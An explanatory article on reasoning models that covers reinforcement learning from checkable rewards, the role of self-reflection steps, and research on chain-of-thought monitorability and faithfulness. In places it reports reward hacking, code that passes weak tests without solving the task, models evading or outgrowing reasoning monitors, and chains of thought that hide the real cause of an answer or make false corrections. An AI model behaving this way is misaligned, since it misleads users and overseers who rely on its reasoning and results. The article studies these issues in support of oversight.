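# Self-reflection, interpretability and reward-driven heuristics in reasoning models

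## Reasoning models, self-reflection and rewards from tests

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working, called a chain of thought, before it gives a final answer. The chain of thought is ordinary text, sometimes thousands of words long, in which the model sets up the problem, tries an approach, and often stops to question what it has just written. Older chat models produced something similar when a user asked them to think step by step. Developers now train models to reason at length before answering, largely on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as competition mathematics and programming.

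Reasoning models have raised two concerns. Self-reflection, meaning text in which a model checks, questions or revises its earlier reasoning or answer, may make the model's reasoning harder for others to inspect. And a model rewarded for writing code that passes automatic tests may learn rules that pass those tests without solving the task. These concerns have different causes, and understanding why requires some knowledge of how the models are trained.

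### Learning from answers a computer can check

The Chinese company DeepSeek published one of the fuller accounts of this training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its experimental model R1-Zero started as a base model, trained to continue text, and went straight into reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. For mathematics problems, a program compared the model's final answer with the known one. For programming problems, the reward was test-based: a checker ran the model's code against predefined test cases. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* describes the scoring in its simplest form, with 1 for a correct attempt and 0 otherwise. During training, R1-Zero's average score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

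Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) uses those scores to train the model. In the simplest form of GRPO, the model attempts each problem several times. Each complete attempt, including the reasoning and the answer, is called a rollout, and DeepSeek used 16 per problem. The training program scores every rollout and calculates its advantage, *A* = *r* − *m*, where *r* is the rollout's reward and *m* is the mean reward of all the rollouts for that problem. The program then adjusts the model to make the text of above-average rollouts more likely and the text of below-average ones less likely, usually with a limit on how far one update can go.

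Suppose a model generates eight rollouts for a coding problem and two pass the tests. The mean reward is 0.25, so each passing rollout gets an advantage of +0.75 and each failing one gets −0.25. If all eight had passed or all eight had failed, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group. *VERPO* (2026) makes this point about its own version of the rule.

The advantage is calculated for the whole rollout and applied equally to every token (a word or piece of a word) in it. If a passing attempt contains one decisive idea, a wrong turn and a recheck that achieved nothing, training makes all three more likely. The calculation also doesn't distinguish a program that solves the task from one that passes only because the tests were too weak to catch its errors.

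The original GRPO formula also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards and averages the result over the length of the rollout. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) showed that both steps bias the training. In the example from *What Broke & Why* (2026), a group split seven to one has a standard deviation of about 0.33, against 0.5 for an even split, so the division triples the advantages in the uneven group but only doubles them in the even one. The length averaging matters more here. Each token in a wrong answer of 4,000 tokens receives a quarter of the penalty it would in a wrong answer of 1,000, so the model drifts towards long wrong answers. R1-Zero's responses grew steadily during training, and many readers took this as a sign of developing reflection. Liu and colleagues argue that some of the growth may be an artefact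 of the formula. Their corrected version removes both steps.

Training usually rewards the final answer and ignores the content of the chain of thought. R1-Zero also earned a format reward for placing its reasoning between the right tags, but the reasoning itself was not scored, and the result was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek's finished model, R1, is an exception. Its training added a reward for the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the target language, which slightly reduced performance, and a later stage scored both the reasoning and the answer for harmful content. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) goes further and proposes a training stage that rewards a chain of thought for carrying information about the model's own output.

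### Three practices called iterative self-reflection

The most familiar kind of self-reflection happens inside a single chain of thought. Partway through an algebra problem, an intermediate version of R1-Zero wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and began the problem again. *DeepSeek-R1* presents this as a skill that emerged from reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues found "Aha" and "wait" in the output of the base model before any such training, which weakens that claim somewhat. Self-reflection did become more frequent in R1-Zero, but they found it was not necessarily associated with higher accuracy.

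In a self-refinement loop, the model completes an answer, criticises it and writes a revision over several turns, repeating the process for as many rounds as the designer allows. The designer also decides what the critic sees, including whether it sees a score. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) uses a simpler second turn, with no revision. After the model finished a response, the researchers asked it questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" and a second model, acting as monitor, read the new output. The new chain of thought helped the monitor more than the new answer alone did, so even one extra turn can produce a different kind of text from the first.

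The phrase can also mean repeated training on a model's own revised outputs. DeepSeek did something close to this with R1. After a round of reinforcement learning, it sampled outputs, discarded the poor ones and fine-tuned on a dataset built from the rest. This was more selection than revision, but a developer could train on revised answers in the same way and repeat the process with the next model. Unlike a refinement loop, this training changes the model's weights, so a habit the model picks up stays with it in every later conversation.

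Evidence about one of these practices does not automatically carry over to the others. In December 2025, OpenAI found that models which think for longer in a single chain of thought tend to be easier to monitor. In November 2026, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* reported that reinforcement learning and model-generated training data can increase a model's control over its chain of thought, and counted this among the signs that models will become harder to monitor. These findings are compatible because the first concerns how long a model thinks and the second concerns how it is trained. Neither establishes what happens in a self-refinement loop.

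### The case for reading the chain of thought

Much of the interest in inspecting this text goes back to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a position paper published in July by 41 authors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere. The paper proposed that an automated system read a model's reasoning and flag signs of misbehaviour, so that a developer could block the action or examine it more closely.

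They gave two reasons to expect this to work. The first is necessity. Nearly all leading models are Transformers, which pass each token up through a fixed stack of layers. A result from the upper layers can reach the lower ones only if the model writes it down as a token and reads it back in. A long enough series of dependent steps therefore has to run through the text, which serves as working memory. The second is propensity, meaning that models tend to think out loud even when they could manage without it. Training that rewards only the answer puts no direct pressure on the chain of thought to look good, so the chain of thought can contain things that the final answer would not. For example, models exploiting flaws in their reward functions have written "Let's hack" in their reasoning.

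Korbak and colleagues called the opportunity to monitor a model's written reasoning fragile and listed ways to lose it. Much more reinforcement learning might make the text less readable as English. Rewards applied directly to the reasoning could make it a worse record of how the model reached its decision, and even rewards on the answer might affect the reasoning, because the same weights produce both. New architectures might reason without writing anything. Korbak and colleagues asked developers to build tests of monitorability, publish the results, and weigh them when deciding whether to train or deploy a model. They also conceded that, although some reasoning must appear in the text on hard tasks, the incriminating part could still be left out.

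That concession is now an objection supported by experiments. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) tests whether a monitor can tell that an attribute of the prompt was one of the key factors behind an answer, and shows that monitors can fail even when the model needed its chain of thought to reach that answer. For example, a model can need the text to do arithmetic but leave out the attribute that influenced its conclusion.

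Guan, Wang and colleagues soon answered the call for tests. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, the source of OpenAI's December 2025 results, they introduced 13 evaluations and a score called g-mean². The team released most of the datasets in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026). The results at that stage were fairly encouraging, as reinforcement learning did no material damage to monitorability across two of OpenAI's large training runs.

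Models have since become harder to monitor. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's account of a model from September 2026, reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in tests that told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI attributes this to Astra's greater control over its written reasoning on simpler tasks and its ability to solve problems in fewer written steps. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes a passage from the system card, OpenAI's technical disclosure for the model, which reports that scores also fell on the standard evaluations, so the decline is not limited to tests that instruct the model to evade monitoring. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening in the institute's own pre-deployment tests. Astra still appears to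 struggle to conceal the reasoning it needs for complex tasks, and OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports no sign of encoded reasoning hidden in innocent text. So far, models' tendency to write out reasoning when they don't have to has weakened faster than their need to write it out on complex tasks.

### Legible, faithful, monitorable, understood

"Harder to inspect" can mean several things, and a model may do well on one of them and badly on another.

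Legibility is how easily a person or model can follow a chain of thought. When DeepSeek-R1 switches to Chinese while answering a question in English, its chain of thought becomes less legible to the user, even if every step is present and correct. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, had a language model grade legibility from 0 to 4 on hard problems that the tested models had solved. Five reasoning models averaged between 97% and almost 100% of the maximum score. The rubric does not penalize exploring wrong paths. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, point out that researchers define legibility inconsistently. One of their measures penalizes backtracking. Another tests how well a weaker model can finish the problem when it sees only part of the chain of thought.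 On that second measure, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi-K2-Thinking and QwQ-32B ranked in the top five of twelve models, though all three are wordy and backtrack often. Whether reflection harms legibility could depend on which measure a researcher uses.

Faithfulness is how far a chain of thought reflects the computation that produced the answer. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, gave a model a history question about Pope Urban II and Jerusalem, and it correctly chose the option about pilgrimage. When the prompt added that a "Stanford professor" favoured the option about trade routes, the model switched. If its reasoning had then cited medieval commerce and left out the professor, it would have been readable but would have misstated why the model chose that answer. Earlier hint experiments, reviewed by Du, Hoyle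 and colleagues (2026) in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, found that models frequently give explanations like this. Mentioning the hint does not prove faithfulness either. In Li and colleagues' selected cases, 73% of the traces mentioned it, but the hint may not have influenced the answer in the way those traces describe.

Readers also can't always tell from the wording of a self-check whether it affects the model's answer. Du and colleagues compared two remarks from one geometry solution, both of the form "maybe I made an error", by restarting the model many times from before and after each one. One remark made no difference to the model's chance of reaching its eventual answer, while the other raised it from about 52% to 94%.

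Monitorability is how well a monitor can predict a property of the model's behaviour from the evidence it sees. It depends on the monitor as much as on the model. In a second study by Li and colleagues, a model analysing some C code wrongly wrote that embedded null characters would cause a buffer overflow. In fact, the functions that measure and copy the string all stop at the same null character. A jury of three OpenAI models was given the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer, and unanimously accepted the analysis. Across 59 such cases, the jury matched the human grade 42% of the time, while always guessing the most common grade would have matched it 53% of the time. Two human graders with the same materials agreed with each other moderately well. The weak point here was the monitor, and longer or plainer reasoning would not obviously have helped it.

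Mechanistic interpretability studies the activations and causal pathways inside the network rather than the text it produces. Li and colleagues applied it to the professor hint. A monitor had already correctly sorted all 22 test cases by whether the hint had changed the answer, which was easy because the final answer alone shows this. They then ran seven tests, copying internal activations from a run without the hint into a run with it, to find a place where the copy would selectively restore the right answer. They could not confirm any candidate, so the behaviour remained unexplained. The mechanism may be spread across the network, or the methods may be too weak to find it.

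### What would count against each concern

The worry about self-reflection can be stated as a testable claim that, for the same model on the same tasks, chains of thought with more self-reflection are less legible and monitors that read them make more mistakes. If monitor accuracy stayed level or rose as reflection increased, that would count against the claim. OpenAI's finding that longer thinking is easier to monitor is some evidence against it, but not decisive, because a long chain of thought may consist mostly of calculation. A cleaner test would hold length fixed and vary how much of the text is reflection. It would also measure legibility and monitor accuracy separately, since a chain of thought that is tiring for a person to read might not be hard for a monitor to read.

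In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained two small models on checkable rewards. They found that most of the gain in monitorability came in the first 300 of 800 steps and depended heavily on the training data. Allowing longer responses during training seemed to reduce the gain, even where it improved performance. Extra length may therefore help a monitor when a finished model is in use but hinder it during training.

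One concern is that training on a test-based reward makes narrow heuristics more common. These are rules that earn reward on the training tests but fail on other inputs the task covers, such as a leap-year function that checks only whether the year is divisible by four. Checking this claim requires hidden tests, which are not used to compute the reward. If the pass rate on hidden tests rises in step with the pass rate on training tests, the claim is false for that model and set of problems. A gap between the two rates is only weak support, because the same gap may have existed before training, and ordinary bugs also cause failures on hidden tests. Stronger support would be a gap that widens during training, with failures concentrated on inputs the training tests left out.

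Either claim can be true without the other. A model might take a shortcut to pass the tests and say so plainly, so that a monitor could easily detect it, but the code would still be wrong. A model might also write pages of rambling reasoning that repeatedly backtracks and then produce a correct program.

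## What reflection steps contribute to the answer

When a model writes "wait, let me check", it may be testing its answer or just repeating one it has already reached. Anyone who wants to know how the model reached its conclusion needs to tell these apart. Researchers have tried to do this by tracking whether answers change after reflection, and by altering individual steps to see whether the answer changes.

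### How often the answer changes

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, collected 3,427 rollouts from each of eight open-weight reasoning models, with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters, on five mathematics benchmarks. The problems ranged from Math500, where the best models score above 95%, to the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. A separate language model marked every line in each chain of thought that stated a possible final answer. Kang and colleagues treated everything after the first such line as reflection. Human checkers agreed with about 94% of the 426 marked answers they reviewed.

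A program then graded each marked answer and compared it with the previous one. A reflection was confirmatory if a right answer stayed right or a wrong answer stayed the same, and corrective if a wrong answer became right. The remaining reflections changed a wrong answer to a different wrong one or a right answer to a wrong one. Over 90% of reflections were confirmatory, and for most models fewer than 2% were corrective.

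Kang and colleagues report that rechecking after the first answer took up 16.8% to 47.8% of all tokens, depending on the model, although the averages in their appendix work out at about 15% to 41%. Accuracy rose by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points between the first answer and the final one.

These figures slightly understate how much reflection helped, because a first answer that is already right leaves nothing to correct. The strongest model, DeepSeek-R1-0528, got the first answer right in 89.1% of attempts and the final answer right in 90.6%. Reflection therefore recovered a net 1.5 of the 10.9 percentage points available, or about 14%. The same calculation gives between 7% and 19% for the other seven models. The effect also varied by model and benchmark. On Olympiad Bench, reflection raised Magistral-Small's accuracy from 68.9% to 77.5%, while on another benchmark a small DeepSeek model's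 accuracy fell from 92.8% to 90.7%.

Models also reflected more on easier problems. Magistral-Small stated an average of 9.3 candidate answers per rollout on Math500, compared with 3.9 on the harder AIME 2024. Repeated rechecking is therefore poor evidence that the model found a problem difficult.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, studied the same behavior in an earlier version of DeepSeek-R1 and in QwQ, a reasoning model from Alibaba. Checks made after an answer corrected five of R1's wrong answers, and all five corrections were formatting changes. In QwQ, the checks corrected no wrong answers and made three right answers wrong. If some of the corrections that Kang and colleagues counted were also formatting changes, then even the small gains they found overstate how much the models revised their reasoning.

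### Why training on reflection still helps

Models trained on reflective text do better than models trained on shorter solutions, which is odd if reflection rarely fixes anything. Kang and colleagues investigated this by controlling how much reflection the training text contained.

The researchers started with mathematics problems that DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen3-8B had solved correctly, and kept only rollouts in which the right answer appeared more than six times. They made six versions of each rollout, cutting the first version at the first answer, the second at the second answer, and so on up to the sixth. After each cut, they added the marker that ends the reasoning and let the original model write its final answer. This produced six training sets with different amounts of reflection. Because longer examples use more tokens, they trimmed every set to 28 million tokens, which left 6,754 questions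 in the set with the least reflection and 3,405 in the set with the most. They then trained two smaller models, Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on each set.

Training on the most reflective set of Qwen3-8B rollouts beat training on the least reflective set by an average of 4.05 points. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of that gain. Reflection after the first answer added only 0.3 points, even though the trained models wrote about 5,600 more tokens of it per rollout. With the DeepSeek-R1 rollouts, reflection accounted for 1.15 of the 3.8 points gained, so its share depends on which model's reasoning the smaller model learns from.

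Kang and colleagues suggest that rechecking exposes the smaller model to several ways of solving the same problem, which helps it solve new problems on the first try. They did not test this explanation directly, but in another experiment they ruled out an obvious alternative, that the models were learning to correct themselves. They varied the share of training examples in which reflection had corrected an error, from none to all of them. The chance that a wrong answer would be followed by a right one stayed between 3.6% and 5.9%, with no upward trend.

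Reinforcement learning showed the same pattern. Kang and colleagues compared two models before and after it. First-answer accuracy rose by 7.7 points in the 7-billion-parameter model and 4.6 in the 32-billion one, while the contribution of later reflection rose by 0.1 and 0.3. This fits the way GRPO rewards every part of a successful rollout equally, idle rechecks included. (Training that pays a model specifically for correcting itself is a different case.)

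Removing reflection steps can lower accuracy even if they contribute little on average. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer, it used 29.9% fewer tokens, but its accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. They then added a small classifier to identify problems likely to benefit from reflection and allowed the model up to three candidate answers on those. This reduced the token saving to 24.5% and the accuracy loss from 3.8 to 2.9 points.

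### Scoring a single step

Counting changed answers does not distinguish a check that would have caught an error, had there been one, from a check that the model ignores. In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two with the True Thinking Score, which estimates how much one step, usually a sentence, affects the model's confidence in its answer.

To read the model's answer partway through its reasoning, Zhao and colleagues cut the chain of thought just after a given step, add "The final result is", and record the probability the model assigns to *y*\*, the answer it gives after its full chain of thought. They then run two tests.

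1. They leave all the earlier steps intact and compare the model's confidence in *y*\* when it sees the original step with its confidence when it sees an altered copy. In the altered copy, each number has moved up or down by 1, 2 or 3. A large difference means the answer depended on this step even with the earlier text to support it.
2. They alter the numbers in all the earlier steps as well and repeat the comparison. A large difference now means the step can pull the model towards *y*\* on its own.

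The score is the average size of the two effects:

TTS = ½ ( |*P*(*y*\* | *C*, *s*) − *P*(*y*\* | *C*, *s*′)| + |*P*(*y*\* | *C*′, *s*) − *P*(*y*\* | *C*′, *s*′)| )

Here *s* is the step, *C* is the text before it, and dashes mark the altered versions. Taking absolute values discards the direction of the effect, because a mistaken step that lowers the model's confidence is still one the model used.

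Suppose a school buys 12 boxes of 15 pencils and gives 30 pencils away. A model writes that 12 × 15 = 180 and that 180 − 30 = 150, then adds, "Let me check: 150 + 30 = 180." The altered check might read "151 + 28 = 183". With invented probabilities for the answer 150, the results could be:

| Earlier steps | Confidence with original check | Confidence with altered check | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
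| Intact | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Altered | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The score is (0.01 + 0.30) ÷ 2 = 0.155. The first test alone would have suggested that the check has little effect, because the model already had everything it needed. The second shows that the check can correct the answer when the earlier arithmetic is wrong.

Suppose another model's confidence moves only from 0.980 to 0.976 in the first test and from 0.102 to 0.100 in the second. The effects are 0.004 and 0.002, and the score is 0.003. Zhao and colleagues treat a step that scores 0.005 or less as decorative, so this model's check counts as decorative. The check is correct but barely affects the model's confidence.

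The 2026 version of the results covers several recent models on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. Nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Larger models generally had fewer decorative steps, but Kimi-K2.6, with roughly a trillion parameters, had more than Nemotron3-Super, with 120 billion. Steps with a large effect were rare. When a small DeepSeek model worked on AIME problems, only 6.4% of its steps scored above 0.3.

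Most of the low-scoring, or decorative, steps were intermediate calculations, but some were self-checks. In a problem about the side of an octagon, for example, the model worked out 10√2 − 10 as about 4.142 and rounded it to 4.14. It then wrote "Wait", recalculated the expression to more decimal places, and rounded it to 4.14 again. Every sentence of the recheck scored below 0.005.

### How far to trust the score

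Forcing an early answer is the most questionable part of the method, because some steps affect the answer only through the reasoning that follows. In one low-scoring passage that Zhao and colleagues print, a model decides how to split a quadrilateral into triangles. It still has to calculate the triangles' areas, so an answer forced immediately after that decision is unlikely to change. The same goes for a remark such as "that can't be right", whose purpose is to make the model go back over its work. Later steps scored higher on average, as this bias would predict, but they are also more likely to state the answer outright. Du and colleagues tested remarks of self-doubt more fairly by restarting a model before and after them and letting it continue reasoning.

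Kang and colleagues' cutting experiment is somewhat reassuring. When they ended the reasoning at a stated answer, the model's final answer differed from the stated one less than 0.5% of the time. But they had selected rollouts in which the model kept returning to a correct answer, and they cut only at points where it had just given one. The result is therefore weak evidence about answers forced halfway through a derivation.

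Altering the numbers can also mislead, because a model may recognise a changed digit as a slip and silently correct it. The step then gets a low score even though the model used it. Zhao and colleagues delete sentences that contain no numbers, so they test a purely verbal doubt differently from a line of arithmetic. On commonsense questions, where numbers are scarce, they had GPT-5 write subtly false versions of each step and again found that most steps had little effect.

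Problem difficulty probably matters too. If a model could answer a question without any working, every step it wrote would score close to zero. Many MATH problems are easy for models of this size, so the shares of decorative steps might be lower on harder problems.

Even so, the score does help identify which steps matter to the answer. When Zhao and colleagues deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps from Nemotron3-Super's reasoning and prompted it with the rest, the model kept most of its accuracy, whereas deleting the highest-scoring steps quickly destroyed its accuracy. They also trained a smaller Nemotron model on 300 pruned examples, which shortened its reasoning on MATH from 732 tokens to 488 and left its accuracy unchanged at 88%.

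Chen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion without forcing early answers. They replaced a step with an incompatible one, let the model continue from there, and repeated this to estimate how necessary the step was on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.41 before they pruned the reasoning and 0.88 afterwards. They tried this on only ten problems, but two quite different methods agree, so many steps are probably dispensable, although the exact percentages are less certain.

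### Checks made before the first answer

Kang and colleagues count everything before a model's first stated answer as forward reasoning. Their count of reflection therefore leaves out a large class of earlier self-corrections, such as when a model fixes a mistake in the middle of a calculation.

In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) mapped these smaller corrections. Their 1,260 chains of thought came from five models, three of them reasoning models, and covered mathematics, science and debating topics. They labelled 31 chains by hand to develop the scheme, then had language models split the rest into short steps and draw links between them. Separate kinds of link connect a step to later remarks that express approval, uncertainty or rejection. For the mathematics and science problems, another language model judged whether each step was logically correct.

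Steps that the reasoning models endorsed were correct 78.1% of the time, compared with 66.2% for steps they were unsure about and 45.6% for steps they rejected. Rejected steps were therefore about two and a half times as likely to contain an error as endorsed ones, so the models' judgments can help locate errors. But they are not reliable, because nearly half of the rejected steps were correct and more than a fifth of the endorsed ones were wrong.

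The model also checked its work more often in the middle of its reasoning than at the final answer, 19.1 times per chain compared with 6.1. When it explicitly corrected an earlier step, 84% of the corrected steps were judged correct, compared with 64% of the originals. About 20% of the corrected steps went on to support a correct final answer, compared with 5% of the originals. This helps to reconcile the two studies, because a model has often made all its corrections by the time it states its first answer.

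Lee and colleagues found that 79.6% of wrong steps had no path to the final answer, usually because the model had abandoned that line of reasoning. Only 14.4% led to a wrong answer. Someone who finds a mistake in the reasoning therefore still has to check whether anything later depends on it.

These paths describe the text and may not match what happens inside the model. Lee and colleagues compared them with a causal measure of how much the wording of a later step changes when one step is hidden from the model's attention. The causal measure predicted the links in the text little better than choosing the nearest steps.

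### Richer reflection and outside help

Chen and colleagues argue that the usual recheck fails because the model repeats its calculation without looking for reasons the answer might be wrong. They give a rare example of deeper reflection from a geometry problem. The model noticed that it had calculated a triangle's area as 81, even though the problem gave part of that triangle an area of 288. It traced the contradiction to coordinates that were meant only for drawing the diagram, and started again without them.

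Chen and colleagues tested whether models could correct their own errors more often. They took 62 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 or QwQ had given a wrong answer and then failed to correct it. They cut the reasoning after the first wrong answer and added instructions, with examples, to find the cause of the error, consider alternatives and change strategy. The models then corrected 43 of the 62 answers, about 69%.

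That result is hard to interpret because Chen and colleagues do not report how many of the 62 a simple second attempt would have fixed. Models that usually solve such problems would surely have fixed some. They also used the prompt only where they knew the answer was wrong, so the experiment can't show how many right answers the prompt would have changed to wrong ones. It does show that the models could fix many errors that their ordinary rechecks had missed. Newer models may recheck better. In MiniMax-M2, which Chen and colleagues tested later, self-monitoring was more common in correct solutions than in incorrect ones, a pattern they had not found in the older models.

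Reflection helped most clearly when an outside detector pointed out the model's errors. *Journey Before Destination* (Uppaal, Htut and colleagues, 2025) studied models that reason about images and measured their visual faithfulness, meaning whether statements about a picture match what is in it. This differs from faithfulness to the model's own computation, since a model can describe a picture accurately and still misreport how it chose its answer. In the paper's method, the detector flags the first statement in the reasoning that doesn't match the image. The model rewrites that statement, with a limited number of retries, and then continues.

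On MMVP, a test of visual perception, the share of false statements about the image fell from 8.4% to 1.7% when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the detector, and the accuracy of the final answers rose from 35.0% to 39.7%. When the 7-billion-parameter model checked its own statements, the share of false ones fell only to 6.5% and accuracy fell to 33.3%. The model could usually rewrite a bad statement once something else had found it, but was much worse at finding it alone. The size of the improvement is a little uncertain because the final scoring was done by Claude 4 Sonnet, which is from the same family as the detector and may make some of the same mistakes.

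### Corrections that change only the wording

Models often follow a first solution with a second or third attempt by another method. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *FoE*, argue that these later attempts do more harm than good. FoE stands for "forest of errors", their metaphor for how one mistake leads to others. On AIME 2025 problems, Qwen3-8B's first solutions averaged 6.9 separate trees of errors, and its later ones averaged 8.1.

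They also tested how Qwen3-8B responds to having its mistakes pointed out, by taking errors from early in its reasoning and inserting prompts at various later points to flag them. When the prompt came during the first solution, the model truly corrected the error 67.1% of the time. Another 32.4% of its responses were false corrections, in which it changed the wording but kept reasoning from the original mistake. In later solutions, false corrections rose to 64.2% and refusals to 31.1%, leaving true corrections at about 5%. Those prompts were also further from the original error, which may explain some of the decline. A reader who saw only the apology and the revised sentence would often think the model had fixed an error that was still there.

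The broader claim that later attempts do harm is less well supported. Jiang and colleagues report that a later solution turned a right answer wrong in 13.0% to 18.8% of cases on AIME 2025, and a wrong answer right in 4.3% to 7.1%. But these percentages exclude every case in which both solutions were right, so they greatly overstate how often a later solution makes a right answer wrong. Their figures, recalculated for wrong first answers only, show that a later solution corrected 1% to 8% of them across AIME 2025 and a set of graduate-level science questions.

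Kang and colleagues found the opposite for the same model on the same competition. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 67.9% at the first answer to 70.8% at the end. The results may conflict because the two teams measured different things. Kang and colleagues compared the model's first answer with its final one, whereas Jiang and colleagues compared whole solutions, and a model can write a faulty second solution without adopting its answer. In both studies, later work rarely corrected a wrong first attempt.

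### Turning reflection up or down from inside

Models reflect more on harder problems and also get more of them wrong, so comparing rollouts with and without reflection can mislead. A better test is to vary the amount of reflection on the same question. *ReflCtrl* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) does this by changing the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text.

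One method splits a model's reasoning into steps and uses phrases such as "Wait" and "Let me check" to label some of them as reflection. It then averages the activations at the start of the reflective steps and subtracts the average for the other steps, which gives a direction in the model's internal space associated with starting to reflect. Adding a multiple of this direction at the beginning of each new step makes the model reflect more, and subtracting it makes the model reflect less.

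At the strongest reported suppression of reflection, QwQ-32B used 20.9% fewer tokens on Math500 and lost only 0.34 points of accuracy. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model used 31.6% fewer tokens and lost 3.84 points. The smaller model's accuracy fell most on problems of medium difficulty, from 60.0% to 53.2%. It barely changed on the hardest problems, probably because the model was already failing most of them. Increasing reflection raised the smaller model's accuracy on Math500 by 0.92 points but used 50.4% more tokens.

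Yan and colleagues also found signs that uncertainty is one trigger for reflection. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the next token was less predictable in steps just before a reflection than in other steps, although the two groups overlapped considerably. They also trained a classifier that used activity along the reflection direction to predict whether an answer was correct. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.850 for a 14-billion-parameter model but only 0.564 for QwQ-32B, so the evidence is weak in the strongest of the three models.

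Zhao and colleagues found a different kind of direction, which affects whether a model uses a step already in its reasoning. They derived it by comparing the activations of high-scoring and zero-scoring steps. In one test, on a set of competition problems, they gave a small DeepSeek model a step with a planted error that it had been ignoring. Adding the direction made the model follow the error and change its answer in 55.0% of cases, compared with 4.0% for a random direction. The results were less convincing in the reverse test, where the aim was to make a model disregard a misleading step. For a small Nemotron model on the same problems, the intervention succeeded in 54.5% of cases, but a random direction succeeded in 45.5%.

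The next experiment looked at cases where a model had written a correct self-check, ignored it and given a wrong answer. Adding the direction at the most effective layer recovered the right answer in about 51% of these cases. The wording of the check was the same before and after the intervention, so a reader could not have told from it whether the model was using the check.

### Reading reflection as an inspector

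The amount of reflection in a chain of thought is therefore a poor guide to how carefully the model checked its work. It is more useful to check whether the reflection affects later steps. After a stated correction, for example, an inspector can see whether the next few steps use the corrected value or return to the old one. This would expose many of the false corrections that Jiang and colleagues describe, and it requires no access to the model's internals.

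Doubts raised in the middle of a derivation are more likely to change the work than checks made after an answer. A reader with limited time should usually focus on the text before the first stated answer, especially steps the model later questioned. The later text still deserves some attention because the model occasionally changes its answer there.

Decorative steps are a bigger problem for explaining an answer than for monitoring, because a sentence can help a monitor predict the model's behaviour without having caused any of it. If a model writes that it intends to exploit a weak test, the remark is worth flagging even if deleting it would leave the code unchanged. This is a reason to be cautious about pruning chains of thought. Kang's and Zhao's teams judged their shortened chains by accuracy and token count, and neither checked whether the removed text would have helped a monitor.

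Almost all of this evidence comes from mathematics. Chen and colleagues also examined 966 chains of thought from Codeforces, a competitive programming site, and found that reflection took up no larger a share of successful attempts than of failed ones. Yan and colleagues report that suppressing reflection had similar effects on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. Neither result shows how often rechecking improved a program.

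The methods used in mathematics would also need adapting before they could answer that. A competition problem has one short answer, so it is easy to see when the answer changes. Important changes to a program are harder to spot, because a single line that handles an empty list can make it pass hidden tests it had failed. Forcing an early answer is also harder when the answer is fifty lines of code, and changing a number by one could break a loop or only alter a comment. Coding models can often run their programs and see error messages, the kind of outside evidence that helped Uppaal and colleagues' models, so their rechecks may correct more errors than those in these mathematics experiments did.

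## How repeated reflection affects the readability of reasoning

Reflection makes reasoning longer and more repetitive, and the text includes approaches that the model tried and dropped. Rechecks take time to read even when they don't affect the answer, because readers can't know in advance which ones matter. The most troublesome problem is that the model can reverse an earlier statement without saying so.

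### One variable, three revisions

Suppose someone asks a model to price a fence. The fence is 60 metres long and has a post every 5 metres, including one at each end. The two end posts are already in place. New posts cost £8 each and delivery costs £10. The model might reason like this:

1. The number of posts to buy is *n* = 60 ÷ 5 = 12.
2. They cost 12 × £8 = £96.
3. Wait, a fence has a post at both ends, so *n* = 13.
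4. Or I could use a price per metre, £8 ÷ 5 = £1.60.
5. The two end posts are already there, so *n* = 12 − 2 = 10.
6. Let me check. There are 13 posts, not 12, so *n* = 13 − 2 = 11.
7. Yes, 13 − 2 = 11.
8. The total with delivery is £88 + £10 = £98.

The answer is right and every sentence is plain English, but checking it is awkward. Step 3 implicitly cancels the £96 in step 2. No other step uses the price per metre in step 4. Step 5 goes back to a count of posts that step 3 had already replaced. Step 8 gives £88 without showing the calculation, so the reader has to find the latest value of *n* and multiply it by £8. If the model had finished with £96 + £10 = £106, the last line would have looked just as natural, and a reader who remembered the £96 might have accepted it.

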